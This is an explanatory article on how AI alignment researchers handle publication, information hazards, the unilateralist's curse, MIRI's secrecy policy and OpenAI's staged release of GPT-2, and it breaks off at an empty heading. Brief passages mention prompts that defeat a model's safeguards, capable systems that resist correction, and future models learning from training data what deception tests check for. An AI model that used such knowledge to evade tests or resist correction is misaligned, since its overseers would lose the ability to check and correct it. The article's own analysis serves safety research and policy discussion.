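# How AI alignment researchers have handled publication, dual-use risk and policy work

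## Alignment research, dual use and information hazards

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Alignment researchers are most concerned with systems at least as capable as people, because such a system might resist correction if it had the wrong goals. In *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg describes the aim as a system with an inner motivation to behave well, or at least one without goals hostile to human flourishing. Researchers train models on human judgements of their answers, look inside them for signs of deception, test them for dangerous abilities, and develop theories about what very capable agents would do.

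The alignment community consists of the people and organisations whose stated reason for working on AI is the risk that advanced systems escape human control. It includes independent institutes such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which began to keep its results internal by default in 2018, safety teams inside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, academics, and funders such as Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. Much of the discussion happens on web forums, chiefly LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum. The community has no clear boundary, and its parts overlap considerably. For example, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues wrote a paper on technology risk at the Future of Humanity Institute, while Open Philanthropy funded the lead author's doctoral research. They tested the paper at meetings there and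 at the Centre for the Governance of AI, announced it in *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, and asked for comments on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Alignment researchers have to consider whether publishing a new training method will bring dangerous systems closer before anyone knows how to control them. Most other machine-learning researchers ordinarily have every reason to publish, because publication brings credit and helps others build better systems, which is the aim of the field. But withholding research creates a problem specific to safety work, because a safety method protects nobody unless the developers of the most capable systems learn of it and use it. Policy work poses a similar difficulty, because people who think a technology could cause a catastrophe have an obvious reason to seek rules for it but may also depend on the companies those rules would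 bind.

### Dual-use research and information hazards

Dual-use research produces results that can be used for both benefit and serious harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne strain of the virus. The details could help someone make a devastating weapon, but they could also help others defend against one.

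An information hazard, often shortened to "infohazard", is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, introduced the term for true information whose actual or possible dissemination may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. False information can obviously hurt people too, but he sets it aside. The category is very wide (a film review that gives away the ending counts), and three of its subdivisions matter most for research:

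- A *data hazard* lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- An *idea hazard* lies in a general idea that a competent developer could work out unaided. Proof that something is possible can be enough.
- An *attention hazard* arises when someone draws notice to a potent idea that is already public. An adversary has countless ways to do harm and gains from learning which of them the experts fear.

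Leaving the technical details out of a paper removes the data hazard but may not remove the idea hazard. The common defence that "this was already on the internet" does not remove the attention hazard. Trying to suppress information can also make matters worse. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

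None of this is an argument for secrecy. Bostrom catalogues hazards without estimating how common or serious they are or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge, so calling a result an infohazard doesn't settle whether to publish it. He writes that "in many cases, the best response is no response". When a response is needed, people can invest less in finding the dangerous information, choose a safer format, or publish more if the danger comes from partial knowledge. He warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests and that scholars are likely to overrate the case for promoting their own field. He also suggests that the best argument for uncompromising openness may itself rest on an information hazard, since convenient exceptions could erode fragile norms of truthful reporting.

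### Three ways in which AI information does harm

The most familiar harm is *misuse* of an existing system. A published prompt that defeats a model's safeguards helps anyone who wants to use the model to commit a crime. This is close to what Bostrom calls an enemy hazard, in which an adversary grows stronger by getting information. Someone can often fix the weakness, so delaying publication may be enough protection.

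Information can also speed up *capabilities in general*, which can cause harm even if nobody intends it. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and the revenue helps fund the next, more powerful model. Alignment researchers call such a gain a capability externality. Bostrom's nearest category is the development hazard, where progress in a field produces capabilities that have bad consequences no matter who holds them. This harm can't be patched. Withholding a result can at most delay it, and nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without a given paper.

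Finally, a text can enter the *training data* of later models, so a description of a test for deception might teach a future model what the test checks for. This risk fits only loosely under Bostrom's "information system hazard", in which some input disturbs a non-human system, since his 2011 examples were worms, viruses and similar disruptions. It also calls for a different precaution, because an author could show the text to any number of people and still want to keep it away from the programs that collect training data.

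### Differential development

Alignment researchers usually judge a paper that could both help and harm by whether it supports differential development, which means advancing protective technology ahead of dangerous technology. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) assumed that nobody can reliably prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential from being developed, but that people can influence the speed of development and perhaps its order. In biotechnology, differential development would mean speeding up work on vaccines, sensors and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons as long as possible.

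Sandberg's survey of attempts to ban technologies, from margarine to nuclear weapons, provides some evidence for the premise. Bans worked better when the technology needed large and visible infrastructure, when few people wanted it, or when a single body could decide and enforce. They tended to fail against cheap, easily copied technology with strong demand, and none was completely effective. Protective technology can modify the dangerous thing itself, as coded locks do for nuclear weapons; reduce the damage from outside, as seat belts do; or replace the dangerous thing, as solar power replaces coal. Applied to AI, the principle favours progress on safety methods over progress on capabilities, and Sandberg reports a very clear interest in that ordering among alignment researchers. The idea has since spread beyond that community. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), a peer-reviewed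 paper, presents a very similar principle under a new name.

Sorting results into the two categories is the hard part. Soviet military censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers used it to build the stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks the approach works best when a protective technology acts directly on its target and worst with general-purpose technologies, which have wide-ranging effects. AI is among the most general-purpose technologies, so the principle is least reliable for the papers to which alignment researchers would most like to apply it.

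A more fundamental disagreement is whether the principle favors developing superintelligence early or delaying it. *Existential Risks* lists superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, on the grounds that people will have to face its dangers at some point anyway and that it could reduce other risks, such as those from nanotechnology. Someone who accepts that argument will worry less about capability externalities than someone who thinks each extra year of preparation matters. Sandberg says people who work on AI safety still widely debate the question.

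### The unilateralist's curse

A researcher who has weighed all this and judged a result safe to publish still has reason to hesitate, because other groups may have found the same result and could publish it too. Suppose ten groups have each found a result that would do more harm than good if published. Each means well and will publish only if it judges publication safe, but each has an independent 10% chance of judging wrongly. The chance that all ten stay silent is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. With twenty groups, it is 88%. To bring the risk from ten groups down to the 10% that one group poses alone, each would have to cut its error rate to about 1%.

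Bostrom and colleagues named this effect the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually someone who has overestimated the prize. In their general model an action has a true value $V^*$, and each of $N$ agents sees $V^*$ plus a random error with cumulative distribution function $F$. When $V^*$ is negative, the chance that at least one agent takes it for positive is

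$$P = 1 - F(-V^*)^N.$$

If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and the true value is −1, a single agent wrongly judges the value to be positive about 16% of the time, and the chance that at least one of four does so is about a half. This happens even though no agent in the model is selfish or biased toward optimism, because the most favourable estimate decides the outcome, and the most favourable of many estimates tends to be too high.

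The 65% figure depends heavily on the groups' errors being independent and on each group acting alone. In every row below, each group's own error rate is still 10%, and in the last two rows the errors are independent.

| How the ten groups decide | Chance that the harmful result comes out |
|---|---|
| Each alone, with independent errors | 65% |
| Each alone, half the time sharing one common judgement | 38% |
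| Each alone, with identical errors | 10% |
| Any two groups in favour are enough | 26% |
| At least six groups must be in favour | about 0.015% |

Groups that read the same forums and take money from the same funders probably make some of the same mistakes, so the alignment community belongs somewhere below the top row. Correlated errors reduce the chance that an outlier publishes, but they also make consultation less useful. If all ten groups make identical errors, a vote goes wrong 10% of the time, as often as any one group would. In a note to *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas acknowledge that real agents have non-independent information and differing prior beliefs, and that a model with both would be far more complex.

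The form of the consultation also matters. If a group needs only one ally to publish, a harmful result still gets out about a quarter of the time. Requiring unanimity would almost eliminate that risk, but it would give every group a veto. If a result is safe and each of ten groups has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, at least one will block it 65% of the time. The same curse therefore applies to vetoes, which is why Bostrom and colleagues apply their remedy to people who can spoil a good project as well as to people who can launch a bad one.

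They call the remedy the principle of conformity and summarize it as "comply in action, defy in thought". In such a situation, each agent should become less ready to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. Agents can start by talking to each other, but this is difficult with dangerous research because, as the 2013 version points out, outsiders cannot judge a secret properly without learning it. Agents who cannot talk can instead require stronger evidence before they act. In one worked example, with true values and errors both drawn from a standard normal distribution, a lone agent should act on any positive estimate, one of two agents only on an estimate above 0.54, and one of four only above 1. Since few people can do this calculation for a real decision, the paper also proposes simpler norms, such as following existing institutions, or imagining how a majority of those able to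 act would vote and abiding by the result.

The obvious objection comes from historical cases such as Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, secret documents on the Vietnam War. Most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against him. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that universal conformity would have left the world better off, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, uses that concession to argue against them. Bostrom and colleagues partly answer the objection by suggesting that people may mainly remember the unilateral acts that turned out well, and that an imagined vote that included the American public might have gone Ellsberg's way. Past societies may also have been so deferential that a push towards unilateral action did them good, in which case the curse would be real but outweighed.

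Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics and asks where it applies. A chemist who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. He argues that the curse matters where society lacks such protection, namely with rare disasters, weak regulation and new technologies. He put future AI, though not the AI of 2016, in all three categories. This seems the right test for a publication decision, which would then depend on what safeguards could prevent the paper from causing harm. Sandberg notes that the curse can also help protective work. A good safety project needs only one funder to believe in it, so having a variety of funders makes it more likely to happen even if most of them misjudge it.

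### Four kinds of policy engagement

Researchers who turn to government can do quite different kinds of "policy work" on, for example, a bill that would require developers to test powerful models before release.

*Technical advice* means explaining to officials what such tests can and cannot detect, without taking a side on the bill. *Policy research* means studying the options and publishing the analysis, perhaps with a recommendation. *Lobbying* means asking legislators or officials to pass, amend or reject the bill. *Public campaigning* means appealing to voters through open letters, advertisements or protests, in the hope that they will pressure the people in office.

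The boundaries matter both legally and practically. United States law limits how much lobbying a tax-exempt charity may do but does not count nonpartisan analysis as lobbying. An adviser's usefulness also depends partly on a reputation for neutrality, which a public campaign can quickly damage. For laboratory staff, the employer's commercial interest complicates all four.

Policy work carries the same hazards as publication. Warning ministers that AI could decide the balance of power between states is an attention hazard, because some of them may conclude that their own country should build it first. Any one organisation can also launch a campaign that changes how officials receive everyone else in the field, even if others in the field would have advised against it.

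## From open research to withholding by default, 2015 to 2020

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research company. In its launch announcement, *Introducing OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2015), it promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, to share any patents with the world, and to collaborate freely with other institutions. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and other donors had committed $1 billion, so the company had no immediate commercial need to keep its results secret.

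The founders also saw openness as a safety measure. Musk argued that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", because then no individual or small group would hold the power alone. This addresses concerns about who will control AI, but it doesn't help if nobody can control it, which is the problem most alignment researchers work on.

OpenAI's early statements allowed for some limits on openness. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), which appeared a day after the launch, quotes a founding statement that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The copy of the announcement now on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely". On an undated "About" page from when it had 60 full-time staff, OpenAI promised never to keep information private for private benefit, but expected to need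 formal processes in the long term for withholding technologies over safety concerns.

Alignment researchers disagreed about openness from the beginning. In *Clopen AI*, an article for the Future of Life Institute (a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies), Krakovna (2016) reported this disagreement both inside and outside the AI safety community. She considered the fear of concentrated power justified and suggested asking which aspects of AI development should be open and which closed.

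### Bostrom's analysis of openness

Bostrom (2016) examines the effects of openness in detail in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He uses "openness" mostly to mean releasing all relevant source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu already published a good deal, so he asks what somewhat more openness would do.

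In the short term, openness would let more people use existing techniques. Code and ideas are non-rival goods, meaning that one person's use doesn't leave less for others, so giving them away costs very little. Bostrom expects this benefit to be small but positive, since so much is already public.

Over a period long enough for new research, a company that can't keep its discoveries to itself may spend less on making them. It would still have some reasons to invest. Doing original research keeps its staff able to understand other people's, and the company has a head start while competitors copy its work. A software firm that gives away a program can sell support for it. Allowing publication also makes it easier to hire the best young researchers, who want to build their reputations. Bostrom can't say whether a rule forcing every developer to be more open would speed up progress or slow it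 down. He thinks one laboratory's voluntary choice to be more open would probably speed it up, although he cites an economic model in which philanthropic research crowds out so much commercial research that growth falls.

He considers faster progress in this period good. For example, road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, and self-driving vehicles might eventually prevent most of those deaths. He takes autonomous weapons, surveillance and lost jobs seriously but does not think they outweigh the benefits. He concludes that almost any increase in openness is desirable from a near-term perspective.

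His long-term analysis, which concerns AI at or above human level, is much less favourable to openness. He assesses openness by its effect on the *control problem*, his name for alignment, and the *political problem*, which is how to get the people who hold such systems to use them for the common good.

Openness might bring advanced AI sooner, and whether that is good depends partly on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the people alive die each year, so someone who cares mainly about the present generation, and expects superintelligence to lengthen lives, has a strong reason to want it early. Someone who gives future generations equal weight should care more about avoiding a catastrophe that would prevent them from existing. For that person, earlier AI might reduce other risks but would leave less time to prepare. Bostrom adds that safety researchers already tend to share their work, so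 more openness across the field would help them less than it helped everyone else. He still gives speed fairly little weight, because he doubts that slightly more openness would change the date by much.

He puts far more weight on competition. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them will reach the final stage at about the same time. Suppose a developer needs six months after its system works to build and test the controls. With a two-year lead it can finish that work and stay ahead, but with a two-month lead it will lose first place to anyone who skips it. A developer whose safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one faces the same difficulty. The unilateralist's curse applies to building systems too, because the more developers there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead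 without safeguards.

Openness has mixed effects on the political problem. Bostrom agrees with Musk that it makes a monopoly on the benefits less likely. But it also makes a "singleton" less likely, meaning a world order that can settle major disputes at the highest level, and he fears what many independent powers would do if some future technology made attack much easier than defence. It is also unclear who would gain influence. Openness favours governments and rich companies if the scarce ingredient is computing power, which they can buy. But if only one last idea is missing, a tiny group could add it to everyone else's published work and win. Bostrom judges the political effects to be negative on balance for someone who wants above all to minimize existential risk.

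Some supporters of openness hoped that many AIs, built by different people, would keep each other in check. Bostrom doubts this, because competition among modern humans did little to protect other hominid species. Developers who share code may also build systems with the same flaw, and those systems could all fail together.

He does find one substantial long-term benefit in outsiders' ability to help with safety. Developers get much more objective feedback about what their system can do than about whether it is safe, so optimism can more easily distort their judgement of safety. Outsiders can correct this, and they may care more about the public good than staff who profit from performance. The argument reverses for an unusually conscientious group, because outside contributors would probably be less careful than its own members.

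Since these effects depend on what a developer shares, Bostrom assesses several kinds of information separately.

| What a developer shares | Bostrom's assessment |
|---|---|
| Source code, algorithms and scientific ideas | Good in the near term, but harmful late in the race because the leader loses its chance to slow down |
| Safety methods and risk analysis | Good, provided that sharing them doesn't reveal too much else |
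| Current capabilities and forecasts | Mixed, since society can prepare but competitors may race harder |
| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good, since rivals who expect to share the benefits have less reason to rush |

A laboratory could publish while advanced AI is distant and stop when it comes close. Results released early would probably have spread by the final stage anyway, so publishing them would not make the race to build it much closer. But Bostrom points out that if a laboratory can stop publishing whenever it likes, its openness doesn't commit it to sharing the benefits of advanced AI, and that commitment was one of the main reasons for wanting openness.

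These arguments are based on incentives rather than measurements, and Bostrom calls them tentative. Much depends on how far publishing algorithms equalizes competitors. If computing power matters most, a company with far more of it than its rivals could keep its lead, and so its freedom to pause, even in a fully open field. The proviso about safety methods became very important to alignment researchers, because some doubted they could explain how to make an AI safe without also explaining how to make it more powerful.

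### Risk assessment before publication

Misuse by criminals and governments is an easier case because researchers can often say what the harm would be. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, February 2018) covered deliberate harm that people might do with AI within about five years, but not accidents or races between developers. Its 26 authors came from universities, policy institutes, OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and elsewhere.

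*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* recommended that AI researchers let the possibility of misuse influence what they work on, and that they contact the relevant people when they could foresee a harmful application. It also recommended that the field borrow methods from areas with more experience of dual-use research, especially computer security, and bring more kinds of people into the discussion. It advised policymakers to work closely with technical researchers and to avoid impeding research without a commensurate benefit. Participants at the Oxford workshop behind the report had said that policymakers who don't understand the technology may write bad rules, and that researchers who fear bad rules or a damaged reputation may avoid the subject, which leaves policymakers no better informed.

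The main proposal for publication was *pre-publication risk assessment*. Researchers would consider what could happen if a capability became widely available, then decide whether to publish it and in how much detail. They could share anything from a vague description of the result, to pseudocode (an outline of the program in ordinary language), to working code with a trained model and a tutorial. The less they share, the more skill and computing power others need to reproduce the result, which makes misuse harder but also slows research and legitimate applications. Brundage and colleagues give the example of software that can imitate a particular person's voice. Full publication might be too risky because criminals could use the software for fraud, but security researchers might need access to it to test defences.

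They also considered ways to restrict access to a result without suppressing it entirely. An institution could hold back a paper until safety measures were ready, while recording who made the discovery so that the researchers still got credit. A developer could also keep a model on its own servers and let people use it remotely, subject to conditions and limits on speed. This makes large-scale abuse harder, but users may be able to reconstruct the model from its answers, and the company running the service gains more power.

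Brundage and colleagues left all these as topics for further study and didn't recommend a particular rule. They asked whether anyone can predict with high confidence which capabilities people will abuse. They also warned against citing misuse to justify secrecy when the real motive is commercial, and asked anyone who adopts new restrictions to explain the reasons publicly.

OpenAI wrote in its April 2018 Charter that it still published most of its research but expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. This division is close to Bostrom's, with technical results becoming less open while safety work stays open. OpenAI was also starting open and closing later, an option Bostrom had warned about. The Charter doesn't specify what OpenAI would withhold or who would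 decide, so outsiders couldn't check whether a given decision came from concern about safety or from commercial interest.

OpenAI first withheld a model on these grounds in 2019, with the language model GPT-2. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, calls that worry "misplaced" in retrospect, and none of its five principles is about publishing research. OpenAI has made some effort to keep the Charter's promise on safety work. Its *Hello World* post introduced a blog for alignment results that were too early or too narrow for a full paper and that it would not otherwise have published. Readers of the blog still can't tell what OpenAI has left out.

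### MIRI's nondisclosed-by-default policy

MIRI went much further. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, explained in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that most of its research was now "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep these results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific expected benefit to safety.

The policy covered MIRI's search for an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure by which most modern AI systems learn. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model to reduce its errors, and can produce a system that works well without anybody understanding how. MIRI wanted a foundation for AI that was as widely applicable but transparent from the start, and was writing software to test its ideas. Soares called the aim "deconfusion", which he described as learning to think about a topic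 without "continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". When he was ten, he was confused about what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, as were the best mathematicians of 1700. Later mathematicians found coherent ways to think about infinity, which students can now learn. Soares thought that people still understood ideas such as "optimization" about as poorly as mathematicians understood infinity in 1700.

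He gave five reasons for the policy, and three of them have little to do with danger. MIRI was in a hurry to reduce existential risk. Its ideas were also too half-formed to be much use to other people, who could wait for a clearer version, just as most scientists could reasonably wait for Maxwell to condense Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of notes on electromagnetism into a few equations. MIRI's researchers would also make faster progress if they didn't have to write everything up or defend their intuitions to a wide audience.

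The remaining reasons concern capabilities. An insight into alignment might help someone build a more powerful system, and researchers found that they could think more freely when they didn't have to worry about this. Even if a worry turned out to be silly, it was better to examine it before publishing than before talking to a colleague. MIRI was already very cautious about such risks. Anna Salamon, a board member, wrote that MIRI had "tried paranoidly" to make sure that logical induction was safe to release. Logical induction is a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and it involved no practical engineering.

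Soares used two pieces of mathematics to explain why he couldn't simply sort MIRI's results into safe and dangerous ones. The first is interval arithmetic. Computers normally round numbers as they calculate, so small errors can build up unnoticed. In interval arithmetic, the computer instead keeps a lower and an upper bound for each number. If a number lies between 4 and 9, for example, its square root lies between 2 and 3. The true answer is guaranteed to lie within the bounds, but the calculation is no faster. If MIRI's discoveries were like this, AI developers could use them to make systems safer but not more powerful, so MIRI should spread them as widely as possible.

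His other example is probability theory. Researchers relied on it to discover machine learning and still use it to understand their algorithms, even though it can't sort photographs of cats by itself and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. A theory of alignment might likewise lead to new ways to build powerful AI, years later and through ideas that its developers never had. In that case it is much less clear that MIRI should publish. Soares thought it was very hard to predict which kind of result an insight would turn out to be, so he favoured caution and possibly very long delays before publishing.

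Bostrom had said that sharing safety techniques was good if it didn't reveal too much else, but Soares was describing work for which nobody could tell how much it would reveal. Bostrom also thought that if advanced AI was far away, openness now would be less harmful, because early results would spread to everyone before the final race, while Soares thought it would be riskier, because other researchers would have more time to turn an insight into capabilities. Both can be right, since Bostrom was thinking about the gap between competitors and Soares about how fast the whole field moves. Bostrom had given speed little weight because he thought slightly more openness would hardly change it. That is plausible for most papers, but less so for the fundamental discoveries MIRI hoped to make.

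Soares's most unusual argument for withholding by default was that it would let researchers think more freely. He reported that many MIRI researchers flinched away from ideas whose effect on capabilities they hadn't yet considered. MIRI tried retreats and designated rooms where everyone understood that no idea would be shared outside without a long process and everybody's active support. Researchers said their brainstorming went further there. Soares compared this to start-up founders who find it easier to concentrate before they announce what they are doing.

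This evidence has some value, but it is weak because it consists of researchers' reports about their own thinking, and nobody compared the closed retreats with equally quiet ones whose results the participants could publish. MIRI later offered another explanation in its *2020 Updates and Strategy* (December 2020), noting that small research retreats often produce unusually good conversations and that much of their energy presumably comes from being novel and short. Secrecy may also have helped, but the reports can't show how much.

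Soares was frank about the costs, which he expected to be substantial:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, because it would have fewer chances to try out collaborations.
- Researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without its ideas.
- MIRI would get less feedback from visitors and outside scientists.
- Donors would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved support.
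- Keeping secrets would take effort and carry social costs.

He planned to work on the hiring problem and wasn't very worried about slowing other people down, since he thought they got little from MIRI's existing papers. He expected the other drawbacks to apply more or less in full. Publishing later would also give others less time to build on a result and make them more likely to waste effort rediscovering it. But MIRI would know more about the dangers after waiting, and it could still share a finding with one trusted group.

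Soares also gave up outreach as an aim for MIRI, which had once put considerable effort into persuading people to take AI risk seriously. He wrote that it was not trying to shift the field of machine learning, build a community or gain any other kind of influence. He accepted that well-targeted outreach could be very valuable, but thought that most people motivated by AI safety were already doing some form of it and that MIRI was better suited to research. Giving up outreach made secrecy easier, because MIRI had less need to show people what it was doing. However, MIRI later made policy and communication central to its work.

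### Reactions and results

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* called the policy the most extreme reaction Axios had seen to worries about dangerous AI research. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step seemed useful "if only so that it generates data for the community" about its consequences. Somebody did have to try such a policy to learn its effects, but some effects are much harder to observe than others. Anyone can notice that papers are missing, but nobody outside the organization can see a danger that those papers would have caused. Other organizations later wrote their own rules, including the alignment company Conjecture in 2022.

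Alignment researchers who discussed the policy online were fairly sympathetic. Several thought it was a bad way to build a field but reasonable for a group that cared only about research progress. One reader had seen the same problem in biosecurity, where experts avoid discussing certain threats in public in case they give someone ideas. The reader agreed that having to separate what you think about from what you can discuss is a real drawback.

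Critics also argued that if MIRI stopped publishing, its future recruits would arrive less prepared, a problem Soares had mostly missed. The people who will make the important discoveries may still be students, and students prepare for a research career by reading what a group has published. One suggested putting rough notes online once MIRI understood a subject well enough to be confident that publishing was safe, since dedicated readers wouldn't need a polished paper. A doctoral student working on closely related questions worried about spending years rediscovering what MIRI already knew. Another participant argued for having several independent teams, because they were unlikely all to overlook the same fatal flaw. That is also a good argument for letting other people see the work, which the policy prevented.

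Staff seem to have applied the rule less strictly than its name suggests. According to one account from inside MIRI, researchers could publish a result without any bureaucracy if everybody on the project thought it should obviously be public. The policy was for people who felt uneasy, because machine-learning researchers face strong social pressure to publish and may call a result "obviously safe" too quickly. This approach is sensible, but it gives every researcher on a project a veto, and nobody outside MIRI would know when someone had used it.

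The feared damage to funding and recruitment was hard to see at first. At the end of 2019, MIRI told donors that their support had helped it double its research team in two years. Only about half of that period came after Soares's announcement, so some of the growth was already under way. In 2020 MIRI received roughly $6.4 million, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, and skipped its usual winter fundraiser. Because one funder supplied about two thirds of its money, MIRI needed to convince far fewer strangers. The same policy might have done much more harm to a group that depended on small donations or competitive academic grants.

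At the end of 2019, MIRI thought it was making steady progress on the new research but regretted having so little to show for it. A year later Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others looked for new approaches. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) described the outcome more mildly, as less concrete progress than expected. MIRI continued to publish other work, including Cartesian frames, a new mathematical description of agents and their environments, but warned readers that its public output was not representative of its research as a whole.

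This counts against the policy to some extent. Soares had predicted that the policy would speed up MIRI's research significantly, and one of his reasons for abandoning the programme was that it had moved too slowly. But nobody knows how fast it would have moved if the research had been public. Soares was unsure whether the problem was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Outside researchers can often tell these apart by finding the mistake in a theory or trying the same idea with better engineering, so keeping them out made the failure harder to understand.

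It is even harder to say whether the secrecy prevented any harm. An outsider would need to know whether the unpublished results could have helped anyone build more capable AI, whether developers would have noticed them if published, and whether somebody else would soon have found them anyway. Even a complete record of MIRI's work would not settle the last two questions. Soares said that practising machine-learning researchers made no use of the theories MIRI had published, which suggests that they might have ignored the secret ones too. But an idea that fails to make AI safe can still help make it more powerful, so the programme's failure doesn't prove that its results were harmless.

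There is some reason to think the benefit of secrecy was small. Soares accepted in 2018 that secrecy would matter less if AI based on deep learning was already close to human level, because MIRI's theories would then have little time to influence capabilities. By 2020 MIRI's leaders were giving up the programme, partly because they thought there might not be enough time for it to succeed. That concern also weakened this part of their case for secrecy.

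MIRI could have allowed a partial check by asking independent experts to read the abandoned work in confidence and say whether any of it looked dangerous, or by releasing the parts that its staff no longer worried about. In the 2020 update, MIRI described the research only in general terms, as an attempt to find practical foundations for AI without gradient descent, which isn't enough for an outsider to judge its promise or its danger.

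## GPT-2 and the search for field-wide publication rules, 2019 to 2021

Three months after MIRI announced that it would keep results internal by default, OpenAI withheld its language model GPT-2 and publicly explained why. It then released the model in four steps over nine months, which let other researchers dispute each decision and try to rebuild what OpenAI had not yet released.

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words and can write by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. OpenAI presented GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence, GPT-2 could continue in the same style for a page or more. About half of its attempts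 were reasonable on topics common in its training text, such as Brexit. It could do badly on technical subjects and sometimes described fires burning under water.

OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2, along with a much smaller version of the model and the code to run it. It kept back the full model, the training code and the dataset because it feared people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI knew some researchers could reproduce the work, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

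All of these reasons concern misuse. OpenAI did not argue that the paper might speed up AI in general, which was one of MIRI's worries. It reported that a larger version of an existing design, with more data, could do tasks nobody had trained it for. In Bostrom's terms, OpenAI withheld a data hazard and published an idea hazard. Howard (2019) similarly argued in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that the hard part of developing a technology is usually showing that a problem can be solved at all.

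### The staged release

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again after six months. The plan to publish increasingly large versions came in May, when the company "revised its stance", as MIT Technology Review put it. OpenAI first gave the smaller models' sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, but the table uses its later figures.

| Date in 2019 | Largest public model | What else OpenAI released or shared |
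|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | The paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples of output from all four sizes; access to the two larger models for selected partners |
| August | 774 million | A technical report and a model legal agreement for sharing unreleased models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | Code and a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

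Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily different users could get coherent text from each size of the model, how much human help the model needed, what people were already doing with it, and how much demand there was for good uses. It also considered how soon others would publish something similar. It judged that many groups could already train a model as large as the one planned for May, so withholding that model would achieve little.

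Four research institutions studied the larger models. Cornell tested whether people believed the text, the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism examined its use by extremists, the University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied detection. In one Cornell experiment, 72% of a group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. The 72% partly reflects human choice, because a person had selected some of the samples, as a propagandist probably would. OpenAI said in August that such results made it more cautious.

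By November, however, publishing the full model seemed to add little risk, because readers gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 for the version already public. But comparing each model only with the previous one can hide a large total increase. The May model had scored 6.07.

The Middlebury researchers showed that they could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a useful system would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy. The difference matters most when synthetic text is rare. If one post in a hundred is synthetic and a detector is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of text, then among 10,000 posts it will catch 95 of the 100 fakes but also flag 495 posts by real people, so about 84%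 of the flagged posts will be real. At 99.9% accuracy, only about 9% will be.

OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no code, instructions or actual cases, and it admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. Even if no misuse had occurred, that could have been because the staged release gave people time to prepare or because the model was never very dangerous. Nobody could tell which, because nobody could observe what would have happened if OpenAI had published the full GPT-2 in February.

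GPT-2's staged release showed that a company could slow down its own release and that some others would do the same. Hugging Face, which builds language software, held back its large model. So did the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI with Grover, a fake news generator they built to study the threat. These decisions were voluntary, and some were short-lived, since the Grover team released its larger models several months later. By November, other groups had released language models bigger than GPT-2, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field one complete example of a staged release.

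### Two students' replications

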